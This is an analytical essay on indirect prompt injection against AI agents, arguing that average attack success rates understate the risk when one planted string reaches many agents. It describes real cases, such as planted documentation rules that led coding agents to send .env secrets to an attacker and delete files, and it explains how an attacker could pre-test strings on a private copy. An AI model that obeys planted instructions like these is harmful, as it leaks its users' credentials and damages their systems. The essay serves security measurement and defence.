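# Why average attack success rates understate the risk of broadcast prompt injection

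## Planted instructions, AI agents and how attack success is counted

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Its user gives it a task, and it may edit files or run commands on a computer to finish it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) describes agents as language models that connect to an outside programming interface to perform an action, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a restaurant reservation. Most of these tasks require the agent to read material its user did not write, such as web pages, code repositories, shared documents and messages from strangers.

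Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this attack "agent hijacking" and lists theft of the user's data and the running of malicious code as typical harms. Researchers usually measure an agent's weakness to it by attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Studies differ in what they count as one attack. A rate that suits an attacker targeting one victim can also mislead about an attacker who plants one text for thousands of agents.

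### How a web page reaches the model

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a continuation. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives the user's request, then repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and takes in its output until it has no more calls to make.

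*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) formalizes the loop by defining a coding agent as a triple $(L, \mathcal{T}, \Sigma)$, where $L$ is the language model, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools and $\Sigma$ is the prompt context, the running text that the model works from. At each step $t$, the agent appends the tool's description, the arguments of the call and the return $r_t$ to $\Sigma$. If the tool fetches a web page, $r_t$ is the text of that page, and from the next step on $\Sigma$ contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page written by a stranger, one after another.

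A model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data when both arrive in the same stream of tokens (Nakibly and Babo 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*), so it may follow an order planted in a page it reads. Some developers train their models to rank the user's instructions above text from tools, a method called instruction hierarchy. Evtimov and colleagues still used simple, manually written injections to divert models trained this way. Attackers can also imitate other parts of the context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tests one version of the planted text that reads like a command from the user, and a second that adds a paragraph imitating the model's own reasoning to justify stealing files.

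An agent may also comply because users often want it to do what a page prescribes. A README, the introductory file of a software project, normally lists the commands that set the project up. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added a malicious step to 500 of these files, for example an upload of configuration data disguised as synchronisation. When the step was written as a direct command, agents carried it out in about 84% of tests. Fifteen people each reviewed three README files from the study, and none identified the malicious step. Such an injection does not need to override the user's request, because the user asked for the setup steps.

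Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party with no access to the conversation could steer the model by placing text where it was likely to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, a comparison that has become more literal now that coding assistants can run commands. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a successful injection in a traditional chatbot produces harmful text, whereas a coding assistant may run commands that steal credentials or alter authentication files.

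### From a documentation entry to stolen keys

Context7, a service of the company Upstash, gives coding agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf current documentation for libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In February 2026, security researchers at Noma Labs disclosed a flaw in Context7 that they called ContextCrush. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes the chain of events they outlined.

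The attacker registers a library on Context7 with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Context7 gives library maintainers a "Custom Rules" field for advice to AI assistants on how to interpret the documentation, and the attacker writes the malicious instructions there. When a developer later asks a coding agent for help with that library, the agent queries Context7, which returns the documentation and the unaltered rules into the agent's context. In Noma Labs' demonstration, the planted rules instructed the agent to search for .env files, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, send the contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files as a supposed cleanup. The agent already had the developer's permissions, so the attacker did not need to break into the machine.

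The attacker never contacts the developer. A routine request for library documentation triggers the attack, according to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Upstash deployed a fix on 23 February, five days after the disclosure, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

A planted instruction can also do damage after the agent that read it has finished. Shmueli, in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, tested a similar chain on Context Hub, another documentation registry, in March 2026. He wrote two integration guides that called for software packages that did not exist, served them to coding agents from a local disk, and checked the files the agents left behind by exact text matching. Some agents added the fake package to the project's list of required software. If an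 attacker had registered that name, the next routine installation would have run the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Some agents also wrote the requirement into CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance that later agents read when they work on the project. Once the developer commits that file to a shared repository, colleagues' agents receive the instruction without visiting the registry. Shmueli develops a competing product, and his prompts told the agents to follow the documentation's setup steps, which favours the attack, but the route does not depend on either fact.

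### One reader or many

The Context7 entry could have reached every developer who asked about the library, while an email to one person's assistant reaches one agent. The email is a targeted attack. The attacker writes it for a particular agent, perhaps with the owner's name, employer and likely tasks in mind, and can send a revised version if the first one fails. In a broadcast attack, the attacker plants a single string of text where many agents will read it, without tailoring it to any of them.

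Greshake and colleagues separated passive delivery, through a public website or a code repository, from active delivery, such as an email. This division resembles the one between broadcast and targeted attacks, but it describes the channel, which does not determine how many agents an attacker is targeting. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on most public projects, but the intended reader is often a single agent that the project's maintainers run to sort incoming issues. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), 24 address a specific agent that the project runs, and 17 of those address the agent that sorts issues. Nine of the 43 name the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up, so these attacks are targeted even though they are posted publicly. By contrast,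 the maintainers write a project's README, and any visitor's agent may read it.

Software releases can also broadcast injections. In *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, Jacobs reports on jqwik, a Java testing library whose developer, Johannes Link, objects to AI-assisted coding. In version 1.10.0, Link added a line to the program's output that orders AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Control characters hide the line from people viewing the output on screen, but any agent that reads the raw output receives it, whatever its model or its user's request. The developer who spotted the line said that Anthropic's Claude recognised and ignored it, but he doubted that every agent would.

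A broadcaster gives up adapting the text to each reader in exchange for reach, the number of agents whose model receives the string. Reach can grow quickly. Researchers at the firm Pandex looked through llms.txt files, in which software vendors publish guidance for AI agents, and found references to packages and web domains that nobody owned. They registered some of those names and put harmless programs behind them that reported back when they ran. The first report came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds that within an hour reports were arriving from a Fortune 500 company, with a few dozen more to follow. Because the agents followed stale instructions rather than injected ones, the episode is evidence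 about how many agents read and trust vendor documentation, not about how often a planted instruction would succeed.

### What the success rate divides

ASR is a fraction, and researchers have to define both parts of it. The numerator depends on what they count as a successful attack. Evtimov and colleagues count how often the agent was diverted from the user's task at all and how often it went on to achieve the attacker's goal. For each of the five models in their summary, the first rate is at least five times the second. The choice can also matter a great deal within one test. On Shmueli's guide to the payment service Stripe, Claude Opus added the fake package to the project's code or requirements in 0 of 40 runs but wrote it into the standing guidance in 15 of 40.

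Denominators vary more. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. A "chat" in the contest is one try of one text on one model in one scenario, and a "submission" is a result the participant then chose to send to the judges. They divide successes by chats, which gives 3.2% over the whole contest. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%. They also removed exact duplicates for each pair of model and scenario, so a text run ten times in the same setting counts once, while ten texts that differ by a word count as ten.

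Other studies use different denominators. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models and report the share that a model carried out. Evtimov and colleagues divide by test cases, built by pairing each of 21 attacker goals with two ordinary user goals. Shmueli tested the same document ten times in each configuration and divided by the number of runs. A study can also report the share of tasks on which at least one attack worked in ten tries, or in a thousand.

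An invented example shows how much these counts can differ on the same data. A team tests one agent on 20 tasks. It writes 50 strings and tries each one once on every task, for 1,000 attempts. Five attempts succeed. String A works on four tasks, string B works on one other task, and the remaining 48 strings never work. In another 25 attempts, the agent starts to follow the planted instruction but does not complete it. The team tries the strings in a fixed order, with B among the first ten and A after them. It sends 40 attempts, including the five successes, to a judge.

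| What the team counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Attempts that at least divert the agent | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Judged attempts that achieve the goal | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| Distinct strings that work at least once | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Tasks broken within the first 10 strings | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Tasks broken by any of the 50 strings | 5 of 20 | 25% |

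Both figures are correct, but they measure success for different attackers. The 0.5% is the chance that a string drawn at random from the 50 works on a task drawn at random from the 20. The 25% is the success rate of an attacker who can keep trying new strings on each task until one works, as someone might when targeting a single victim's assistant. This rate can only rise with more tries, so two such rates are comparable only when both attackers had the same number of tries. The data also don't show whether string A would work on the same four tasks again, because a model's output varies from run to run and the team ran each pairing once.

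Someone who plants a page can test many strings before picking the one it will carry, so neither description fits. String A works on 20% of the tasks, even though the average over all attempts is 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest. If 10,000 agents read one page with a planted instruction, multiplying by that rate predicts about 50 successful attacks. But the rate doesn't show whether the successes in the contest came from many weak strings or a few strong ones, or whether the 10,000 agents and their tasks resemble those in the test.

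## When one string matters more than the average

How much the best string can outperform the average depends on how successes are distributed across strings and readers. A table of probabilities makes this precise.

### The table behind the average

Give each string the attacker could plant its own row, and each reading context its own column. A reading context is everything that differs between two agents reading the same string: the model, the user's task, the tools, and the form in which the page reaches the model. The cell for string $s$ and context $c$ holds $p(s,c)$, the probability, over repeated runs, that the string makes an agent in that context carry out the attacker's goal. With $m$ strings and $n$ equally common contexts, the chance that string $s$ works on a reader picked at random is its row mean,

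$$r(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}p(s,c).$$

If some contexts are more common than others, each column counts in proportion to its share of the readers, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Three rates then follow from the table:

$$A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}r(s),\qquad B=\max_{s}r(s),\qquad C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\max_{s}p(s,c).$$

$A$, the attempt-averaged rate, is the mean of all the cells, or the chance that a randomly chosen string works on a randomly chosen reader. $B$, the best-string rate, is the share of readers that the single most successful string works on. $C$, the per-task search rate, takes the best string for each context separately and then averages. $C$ suits a targeted attack, but a broadcaster has to use the same string for every reader, so $B$ is the rate that matters for a planted page.

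These rates always satisfy $A\le B\le C$. $A$ is the average of the row means and $B$ is the largest of them, so $A\le B$. Let $s^*$ be the string with the highest row mean. In every column, $p(s^*,c)\le\max_s p(s,c)$, and averaging both sides over the columns gives $B\le C$. $A$ equals $B$ only if every string has the same row mean, and $B$ equals $C$ only if some string succeeds at least as often as every other string in every context.

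An invented example shows the gaps. Contexts 1 and 2 are coding agents setting up a project, context 3 is a browser agent comparing prices, and context 4 is an agent that ignores every injection in the set.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| String 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| String 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
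| Best string for the context | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 |

The twelve cells sum to 2.6, so $A$ is about 0.22. String 1 has the highest row mean, so $B$ is 0.45. An attacker who can switch strings between contexts reaches $C=0.65$. If the researchers leave out the useless third string, $A$ rises to 0.325 while $B$ and $C$ stay the same. The average therefore depends partly on how many useless strings were tested, which doesn't affect how well the best string works.

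$A$ limits $B$ only loosely. No row mean can exceed the sum of all the row means, so $B\le mA$, and this bound gets looser as the number of strings $m$ grows. In a test of 50 strings with an average of 0.5%, the best string can reach at most 25%. With 1,000 strings and an average of 0.4%, the bound is 400%, so the average doesn't limit the best string at all.

Published search rates can exceed $C$ because the attacker in these tests may be able to retry as well as choose. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. A request that succeeds in 1% of runs has a probability of $1-0.99^{392}$, about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 runs. They cite a comparison in which Huang and colleagues gave their own method the best of 392 responses to each request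 and a rival method a single response, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. An agent that visits a planted page once gives the attacker only one response. Measurements that approximate $A$ and $C$ can therefore differ greatly. Across seven agents in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original injections worked on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, and up to 64 tries per task raised this to 30.66–95.41%.

### Two worlds with the same average

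Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strings and finds an average success rate of 0.4%, and 10,000 agents then read a page that carries one of these strings. The average could come from five strings that each work on 80% of readers and 995 that never work, or from 1,000 strings that each work on 0.4% of readers.

| | Concentrated world | Even world |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt-averaged rate $A$ | 0.4% | 0.4% |
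| Best-string rate $B$ | 80% | 0.4% |
| Agents that fall to the best string | 8,000 | about 40 |
| Agents that fall to a random string, on average | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that a random string takes nobody | 99.5% | practically 0 |

Multiplying the readership by the published rate gives 40 successful attacks in both worlds. If the attacker plants the best string, that estimate is right in the even world and too low by a factor of 200 in the concentrated one. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because more attempts would only narrow the uncertainty around 0.4%. The researcher has to look at how the successes are divided among the strings to tell the two worlds apart.

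Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of different distributions with nearly the same average. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with the randomness. Many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed.

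That change helps an attacker who can retry, since a small chance of success adds up when repeated 49 times. It would do little for a broadcaster, who needs one text that is likely to work on many readers. The same average can therefore come from weak successes spread over many cases, which favour an attacker who retries, or from strong successes concentrated in one string, which favour a broadcaster.

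### Choosing a string and sharing its outcome

When attack success is concentrated in a few strings instead of spread evenly across all strings, the attacker can choose a strong string, and readers tend to be compromised together or not at all. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the first raises the expected number of victims.

Suppose the attacker picks a string at random. Each of the $N$ readers is then compromised with probability $A$, so the expected number compromised is $NA$. This holds even if the readers' outcomes depend on each other, because expectations add regardless of dependence. In the concentrated world, a random string compromises about 8,000 agents with probability 0.5% and none with probability 99.5%, which averages to 40. In the even world, if the readers' outcomes are independent, the number is almost always between 25 and 55. Sharing the outcome makes the results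 much more spread out without changing the expected number.

An attacker who picks the best string expects $NB$ victims instead, and most of the uncertainty about the outcome also disappears. If the chosen string in the concentrated world succeeds against each reader independently with probability 80%, the number of victims has a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of only 40.

The two effects can also occur separately. Suppose an attacker has one string, no way to test it, and 10,000 target agents that all run on the same model. If there is a 0.4% chance that the model obeys the string in every context, and otherwise it never does, then either all the agents obey it or none do, and the expected number is still 40. Now suppose that one of 1,000 strings works on 2% of readers, independently of each other, and the rest are weak. An attacker who finds that string gets about 200 victims every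 time.

Shared outcomes still matter to anyone who has to absorb the losses. Insurers and bank regulators often look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In the concentrated world, half of the worst 1% of randomly drawn strings are strong and half do nothing, so the expected shortfall is 4,000 of the 10,000 agents, or 40%. It stays at 40% if the readership grows to a million. In the even world, the expected shortfall is about 57 agents, and it shrinks towards 0.4% of readers as the readership grows.

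Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar result for a fleet of agents that share one foundation model (a general model on which many products run). The shared model sets a minimum for the fleet's expected shortfall, and adding more agents doesn't lower that minimum. They call their paper preliminary and their numerical parameters illustrative, so it supports the structure of the argument but not any estimate of the effect's size.

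### What a second run reveals

Running a successful string again gives a cheap way to tell a few strong strings from many weak ones. Fix one reading context, so that each string has a single success probability $p$. Pick a string at random, run it once, and run it again in the same setting. The first run succeeds with probability $E[p]$, the average of $p$ over the strings. Given the string, the two runs are independent, so both succeed with probability $E[p^2]$. The rerun rate, the chance that a string which has worked once works again, is therefore

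$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=E[p]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{E[p]}.$$

If all strings are equally good, the variance is zero and the rerun rate equals the average. Any difference between strings raises the rerun rate, because a success is more likely to have come from a strong string than from a weak one. The rerun rate is 80% in the concentrated world, where each strong string has an 80% chance per run, and 0.4% in the even world, where every run has a 0.4% chance. The two worlds have the same average, but a few dozen reruns of successful strings would distinguish them.

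The rerun rate is also a lower bound on the best string's success rate in that setting. Since no $p$ exceeds the maximum, $E[p^2]\le p_{\max}E[p]$, and dividing by $E[p]$ gives the bound. Suppose 995 strings work 0.1% of the time and five work 60% of the time. The average is again about 0.4%. A quarter of first successes come from the weak strings, so the rerun rate is 45%, below the 60% of the best strings.

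Reruns also help with judging errors. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is $\alpha$, and a judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, the measured success rate will average $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4% and the judge catches every real success but also accepts 1% of failures, the measured rate will average about 1.4%, and roughly seven in ten of the measured successes will be false. A false success caused by a chance misreading of one output will usually disappear on a second run, although a judge can make the same mistake twice.

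A high rerun rate shows that some combinations of string and context work reliably, but the same string may fail in other contexts, so the rate does not prove that a string suits a broadcast. In the table of three strings and four contexts, a successful string works again 87% of the time in the same context, but only 37% of the time on a new reader drawn at random. The rate for a new reader, $E[r^2]/E[r]$, has the same form as the rerun rate but uses row means. It is a lower bound on $B$, which is 45% in that table. The gap can be much wider in the even world. If each string there works every time on its own 40 readers and never on the others, the rerun rate is 100% and the best-string rate is still 0.4%.

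### The cost of finding the string

The best string is useful only to an attacker who can find it. If a share $q$ of strings work and the attacker draws them at random, finding one that works takes $1/q$ tries on average, or 200 tries when $q=0.5\%$. The chance of finding at least one within $k$ tries is $1-(1-q)^k$, which for this $q$ reaches 50% at 139 tries and 95% at 598.

Strings that work only 80% of the time raise the average search to 250 tries, because the attacker will sometimes discard a good string after one unlucky run. The attacker also has to retest each apparent success. If success is concentrated in a few strings, a retest usually confirms it. If every string instead has an independent 0.4% chance on each run, the first success still takes about 250 tries on average, but almost every retest fails, and the attacker learns that no string is worth planting.

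The attacker can do all of this before publishing anything. Many agents are products that anyone can install, so an attacker can serve test pages to a private copy. Shmueli did this for research when he served planted documentation guides to coding agents from a local disk. Nobody who later reads the page sees the 597 failures. If the agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may notice the tests. The attacker's copy may also differ from the readers' agents in its settings, tools or version, which makes the tests less predictive.

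The number of test runs an attacker needs to find a working string doesn't depend on how many agents will read the page. In the concentrated world, 598 test runs for 8,000 victims is less than a tenth of a run per victim, and a page with a hundred times the readers needs no more tests. Nagaraj and Lee's model of intentional attacks has the same asymmetry. When the attacker's prize grows in proportion to the fleet and the cost does not, the lower bound on the fleet's losses rises with its size.

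An attacker can also do better than drawing strings at random by varying those that have partly worked. But even random drawing finds stronger strings as the number of draws grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances, and estimated how likely each query was to draw out harmful information. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. From a sample of 900 queries, they could predict it at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

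The study's comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores and used that curve to estimate the score of the strongest query. The estimate was too low in 72% of cases, against 34% for a method that used only the ten highest scores. Typical queries therefore often made the worst one look safer than it was. These queries came directly from a user in a single setting, so the study covers how the best string improves with search but not whether it would work across many reading contexts.

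### When the best string is no better than the average

If all the strings are about equally weak, an attacker gains little by choosing the best one. $B$ is then close to $A$, and multiplying the average success rate by the readership gives a good estimate of the number of successful attacks. That number can still be large. At a 0.4% success rate, an average string on a page with a million readers yields 4,000 successful attacks.

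The argument also fails for strings that work only in one context. Suppose there are 1,000 strings, each of which works on a different 0.4% of readers, and together they cover every reader. An attacker who can match the string to the reader always succeeds, so $C$ is 100%, but the best single string works on only 0.4% of readers. A high per-task search rate alone is therefore poor evidence of broadcast risk.

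There is some evidence that tailoring an attack to its target helps. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, in tests, knowing the correct names of the user and the model raised the attack's success by 4.1%, while wrong guesses slightly lowered it. A page read by thousands of people's agents cannot name each user.

The same tests also show that a single string can work nearly as well as one chosen for each task. Picking the most effective of four fixed phrasings for each task added only 2.5% over using the best one throughout. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), one way of framing the injection succeeded in 75% of 20 scenarios, and picking the best framing for each category of scenario also gave 75%. Both comparisons involve a handful of phrasings and a modest set of tasks. An attacker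 who could write a new text for every task might gain much more.

An attacker who cannot test strings beforehand has to pick one at random, and so can expect only the average success rate. This could apply to an agent that a company runs internally and that outsiders can't query, or to someone who plants a text for an agent that hasn't been released yet. Attackers who can test a little fall between the average and the best string's rate. Someone who tries 600 strings on three tasks may pick one that happens to suit those three, and it will tend to succeed less often on the wider readership than it did in the tests. The best string's rate across the whole table is an upper limit that a real attacker approaches only to the extent that the tests resemble the readers.

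### From software monoculture to shared models

Security researchers worried about one attack that fits many targets long before language models could act on web pages. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (*CyberInsecurity*, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture. By their figures, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that Nimda and Slammer had spread so fast because the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers". In the terms of the table, nearly every column was the same, so an exploit that worked on one computer worked on almost all of them.

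Geer and colleagues also explained why backups offer little protection. Redundancy helps against random faults, because two machines rarely break by chance on the same day, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw both machines share. They recommended using different kinds of systems instead. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of a popular product the "monoculture penalty." Attackers prefer common targets, and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. The preference for common targets also applies to planted strings, since the attacker tests on whichever agent has the most users.

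Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* later calculated a single company's risk. If one infected machine is enough to infect the rest, a company with $y$ machines escapes only if every machine does, so its risk is $1-(1-x)^y$, where $x$ is the risk of each machine. For 5,000 machines, the risk passes 50% once $x$ reaches about 1 in 7,200. The same formula applies to an attacker's search, with strings in place of machines. But an infection spreads between the company's machines, whereas a planted string has to work on each reader separately unless an agent passes it on.

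Security researchers also objected to the monoculture argument. Schneier (2010), who had signed the 2003 report, pointed out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that machines with the same operating system still differ in their networks, antivirus software, updates and settings. The Storm worm reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. That is a row mean of at most about 1%, even in a monoculture, but it is still millions of machines. He added that diversity is expensive and that two varieties are hardly better than one. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, had called the usual argument misleading and recommended a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which software makes each copy of a program slightly different. An operator then keeps the savings of a single product, while an exploit that works on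 one copy may fail on another.

The gap between $B$ and $C$ also appears in image recognition. The usual attack computes a small change to the pixels of one image so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would work on most images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats this universality as an added constraint, because the change may not depend on the image. An added constraint can lower the best achievable result but never raise it, so $B\le C$ holds here too.

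Having to use one change for every image reduced success surprisingly little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their changes on 10,000 images, and under one of the two size limits they tried, these changes fooled six classifiers on 78% to 94% of new images. The rates were almost the same on the original images, so the changes were not just overfitted to them. Even a change computed from only 500 images fooled one classifier on more than 30% of new ones. Changes made for one classifier fooled the others less often, on 39% to 74% of images. Results from 2016 image classifiers are a poor guide to the rates for language agents, but they show that a single input can work across very varied contexts.

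Separately, researchers have studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, even if nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own judgement, the second firm often has a different favourite who is still available, and under the model's conditions this person is a better hire on average than the algorithm's second choice. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither had it.

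The harm in this hiring model comes from the two firms competing for the same candidates. Agents that read a planted page don't compete with each other, so sharing an underlying model raises the expected number of victims only when an attacker chooses the string to exploit it. The size of the welfare loss is also in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk, but it leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

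*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures shared failure by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For two readers of one randomly chosen string, the same ratio is 200 in the concentrated world and 1 in the even world. In one of the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data had nearly the same error rates as models trained on separate samples from the same source, but they generally failed the same people more often.

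Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for shared foundation models. In image tasks, models trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often than models built on the foundation model CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among models built on a shared foundation model, failures overlapped most when developers left it unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top. Agents that run on the same hosted language model and differ only in prompts and tools most resemble this last arrangement, which is a reason to expect some overlap in which attacks work on them.

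Recent writing on AI agents mostly assumes this overlap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents on the same base model can "fail simultaneously on the same inputs", which defeats the purpose of having one agent check another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research reporting that models represent the world more similarly as they grow, so even different models may share weaknesses. By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's perspective, notes that each provider maintains several model families with different failure modes, which limits how many agents one flaw can affect.

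Schneier's point about two varieties applies here. If half the agents in the concentrated world use a second model on which the five strong strings never work, the best of those strings hijacks 4,000 agents instead of 8,000. An attacker who also finds a strong string for the second model can put both strings on the page. If they don't interfere with each other, the total returns to 8,000, with about twice as much searching.

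## What red-teaming competitions show

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its developer's agreement, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Anyone can enter a public competition, and the organisers pay for successful attacks and record every attempt. They can then rerun a successful text, try it on other models and search for near-copies. The results can help show whether a low average success rate comes from a few strong texts or many weak ones.

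The security company Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming competition between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan put the rates for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49% and said that an attack designed for one model often worked on others. The competition counted many kinds of policy violation, including unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions, so its rates aren't comparable with those of a contest about hidden instructions alone. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic tested its Claude models on a benchmark of the same name until they had nearly saturated it, then switched to a benchmark for indirect injection.

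### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan designed its next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) summarised the results for the company in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The average of 3.2% per chat, cited earlier as an example of how denominators differ, comes from this contest.

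The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as an email account or a smart-home controller, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen. A participant chose a scenario and a model whose name the organisers had hidden. The contest page showed the developer's instructions to the agent, the user's request, and the tool output the agent was about to read, with a blank for the attacker's text. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to write a product review, and the blank is a comment inside another customer's review. The participant also knew exactly which harmful action to make the agent take. After each attempt, the page displayed the agent's response and the scores, and the participant could revise the text and try again.

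An attempt succeeded only if it satisfied two judges. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the expected one. The prompt judge was a language model that read the agent's final turn, without the planted text, and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, typically whether the agent had hidden that it was following a planted instruction or had given the user a false reason for what it did. In one failed attempt, the attacker wanted an agent to buy three packs of coffee instead of one. The agent bought the single pack the user had asked for and mentioned nothing suspicious, so it met the prompt judge's criteria but not the tool judge's.

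Requiring concealment lowers the success rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions also satisfied the prompt judge, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who plants a page to steal access keys may not need concealment, because a warning would reach the user only after the keys were stolen. For that attacker, 2% is a better estimate of the average success rate than 0.5%. Concealment still matters to an attacker who wants the page to stay up, since a warned user can report it.

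### Average rates and broken scenarios

For each model, Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second measure covers 37 scenarios because the organisers excluded four they had used in a pilot.

| | Attempts | Attack success rate | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
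| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |

Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus, but participants broke less than three times as many scenarios. The attack success rate approximates the attempt-averaged rate $A$. The share of scenarios broken is a per-task search rate, measured after a few hundred tries per scenario by people who could adapt their text each time.

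Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws the same distinction for tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI uses the success rate to measure how often an attack works, and treats the share of broken scenarios as a sign of whether a determined attacker can find a way in at all. Indirect injections rarely worked on Beam, but persistent automated search could still find a working one in most scenarios.

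The two figures for Opus also show that some scenarios were much easier to break than others. Its 12,000 attempts come to about 325 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios (80%), but they broke 13. They may have neglected some of the others, since the organisers didn't control how people spent their effort, but the gap is large enough that at least part of the concentration of successes seems to come from the scenario instead of the attack text.

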